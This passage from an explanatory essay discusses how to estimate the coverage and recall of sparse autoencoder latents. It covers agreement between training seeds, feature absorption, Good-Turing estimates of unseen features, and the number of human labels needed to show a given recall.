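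Agreement between training runs can overstate coverage when some concepts are easier to learn than others. Suppose half of all concepts are common and get a latent in every run, while the other half are rare and each get one in 10% of runs, independently. Each run's dictionary then covers 55% of the concepts. But if one dictionary has a latent for a concept, there is a 92% chance that another does too. Treating the runs as independent across all concepts would therefore give a coverage estimate of 92%.

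Real dictionaries show a similar dependence on frequency. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) matched latents across TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. The average similarity was 0.96 for latents that fired most often and 0.51 for those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens. They also simulated activations from 400,000 features, most of them very rare, and concluded that SAEs learn the rarest features inconsistently or not at all. Features that no run learns don't lower the agreement between runs.

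Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents fire less often than stable ones and respond more to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. They rarely reappear individually, but as a group they span much the same directions in every run. In a simulation, features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others nearly always did. Different seeds may therefore often divide the same region of activation space in different ways, and a second division gives little information about concepts outside that region.

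High agreement between runs seems to be a good sign in some respects. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on synthetic data with known features. Methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. But the synthetic features occurred independently, so there were no parent and child features and no absorption. Nelson and colleagues' theorem allows two runs to agree completely on an absorbed dictionary.

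Agreement between directions is also weak evidence that latents fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents in perfectly accurate dictionaries can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input. Latents with different directions can also fire on the same inputs. They therefore also compare activations, weighting each latent by how strongly it fires. In an idealised case where only one of two SAEs absorbs a parent feature, their method matches part of the other SAE's parent latent to the absorbing latent. The size of that part equals the share absorbed, which would be 20% in the toy example. If both SAEs absorb the same cases, the method finds no difference between them.

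Low agreement doesn't prove poor detection either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, but the best single latent identified a labelled concept almost as well with the smaller amount as with the larger.

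Estimating recall from overlap requires knowing how often one seed's latent misses the cases that the other seed's latent misses. These studies don't report that rate. It would be easy to measure first for first-letter concepts, since their labels require no manual annotation. Shared misses seem likely because both SAEs are trained on the same network and text, under the same sparsity pressure. If two latents each catch 80% of cases and miss the same 20%, their estimated recall would be 100%.

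### Counting what has not yet appeared

Another statistical tool, the Good-Turing method, estimates how much a sample has left out. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. If you catch butterflies and note the species of each, the method estimates the chance that the next one belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of butterflies caught. If many species have been seen only once, many more probably remain unseen.

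A butterfly has one species, but a text can contain many concepts. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, adapt the method to such cases. If feature $j$ appears in each input with probability $p_j$, the expected number of new features in the next input, after $n$ inputs, is

$$\sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^n$$

The sum $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n$ equals the expected number of features seen exactly once in $n+1$ inputs, divided by $n+1$. When $n$ is large, dividing the number of features seen exactly once in $n$ inputs by $n$ therefore gives a good estimate of the sum.

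This is straightforward to apply to an SAE, although the example below is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose that in a million tokens from unrelated texts, 2,000 latents fire exactly once. The next token should then activate, on average, 0.002 latents that haven't fired before, or one every 500 tokens. This could help tell dead latents from very rare ones.

The estimate doesn't include concepts the dictionary lacks, because a concept without a latent is never counted as seen or unseen. If every latent in Anthropic's largest dictionary had fired many times, the estimate would be zero, even though about 40% of London boroughs failed the test for having a latent. The estimate also doesn't measure misses by latents that have already fired.

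Pooling SAEs trained with different seeds also can't show how many concepts are missing. Across nine SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of the latents in an average SAE appeared in no other. By the Good-Turing formula, about 35% of the latents in a tenth SAE would also be new. Many of those might only divide up a region that known latents already cover, and the total would still leave out any concept that no seed learns. To count missing concepts, people would have to list the concepts in a sample of texts without using the dictionary, then check which ones have latents.

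The estimate can also be imprecise. With an average of 100 active latents per token and a million tokens, Ayed and colleagues' worst-case bound allows a typical error of 0.014, seven times the estimate in the example. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* proves that no estimator gets the proportion right for every possible set of frequencies, even with unlimited data. With unlimited data, the Good-Turing estimate does get it right when the frequencies have a suitably long tail of rare features, which is plausible for language.

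### What it costs to label the silent inputs

The direct way to measure misses is to label random inputs on which the latent is silent. Suppose a concept appears in one of every 10,000 inputs, and someone wants to show that a latent's recall is at least 90%. At exactly 90%, the latent misses one case in every 100,000 inputs. The chance of finding no miss among $N$ silent inputs is then about

$$e^{-N/100{,}000}$$

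If somebody labels about 300,000 random silent inputs and finds no case of the concept, they can be 95% confident that recall is above 90%. At ten seconds per label, this would take one person about five months of full-time work.

In general, the number of labels needed to show a recall of at least $R$ is about $3/(\pi(1-R))$.

| Prevalence | To show recall of 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
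| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 6 million | 30 million | 300 million |

These sample sizes are minimums, because a latent passes only if the sample contains no misses. A latent with a true recall of 95% would average 1.5 misses among 300,000 silent inputs and would pass only 22% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the test would have to allow up to 12 misses in about 1.9 million inputs.

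Nearly all of this effort goes into finding positives, the inputs that contain the concept. A random sample of 29 positives would be enough, because a latent with 90% recall has less than a 5% chance of firing on all of them. Anything that supplies representative positives could cut the effort about ten-thousandfold. Keyword searches and generated texts supply positives easily, but these may not be representative, for the reasons given earlier.

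### Ways to cut the cost

A language model can screen the silent inputs so that people label only the ones it flags. Suppose it screens 330,000 random silent inputs and flags 1% of them, and people find the concept in none of those 3,300. If the model flags at least 90% of the cases that the latent misses, this result supports the same conclusion as before with about a hundredth of the human labels.

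The result then depends on that 90% holding for the cases that the latent misses, which may be unusually hard for the model as well. Screening saves work only to the extent that this is assumed, because checking it without an assumption means labelling the inputs that the model didn't flag. Showing that these contain at most half of the permitted misses would take about 600,000 labels, twice as many as labelling at random without screening.

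The latent's own score before the cutoff can also guide the search, though less well for absorbed cases. A researcher can label high-scoring inputs more often and weight each label by one divided by the chance of selecting that input, which corrects for the uneven sampling. The estimate is then right on average, but a single miss among the rarely selected inputs can change it greatly.

A small labelled study can also make a larger unlabelled one more precise. For tuberculosis tests in cattle, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* recommends a pilot study with a trusted reference test, followed by a Hui-Walter study without one. For an SAE, people could label a few hundred inputs on which several detectors fire or disagree, and use those labels to estimate the false alarm rates. The larger study would still depend on conditional independence, and the labels wouldn't reveal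 cases that every detector misses.

Choosing text where the concept is common also reduces the number of labels needed. If one in a hundred messages on a medical forum mentions a certain disease, 3,000 labels are enough to show 90% recall there. The result applies to general text only if people mention the disease in similar ways there. A researcher can test part of that assumption by collecting passing mentions from elsewhere and checking whether the latent fires on them. Any mention it doesn't fire on is a confirmed miss, but repeated successes are evidence only about the kinds of mention the researcher thought to collect.
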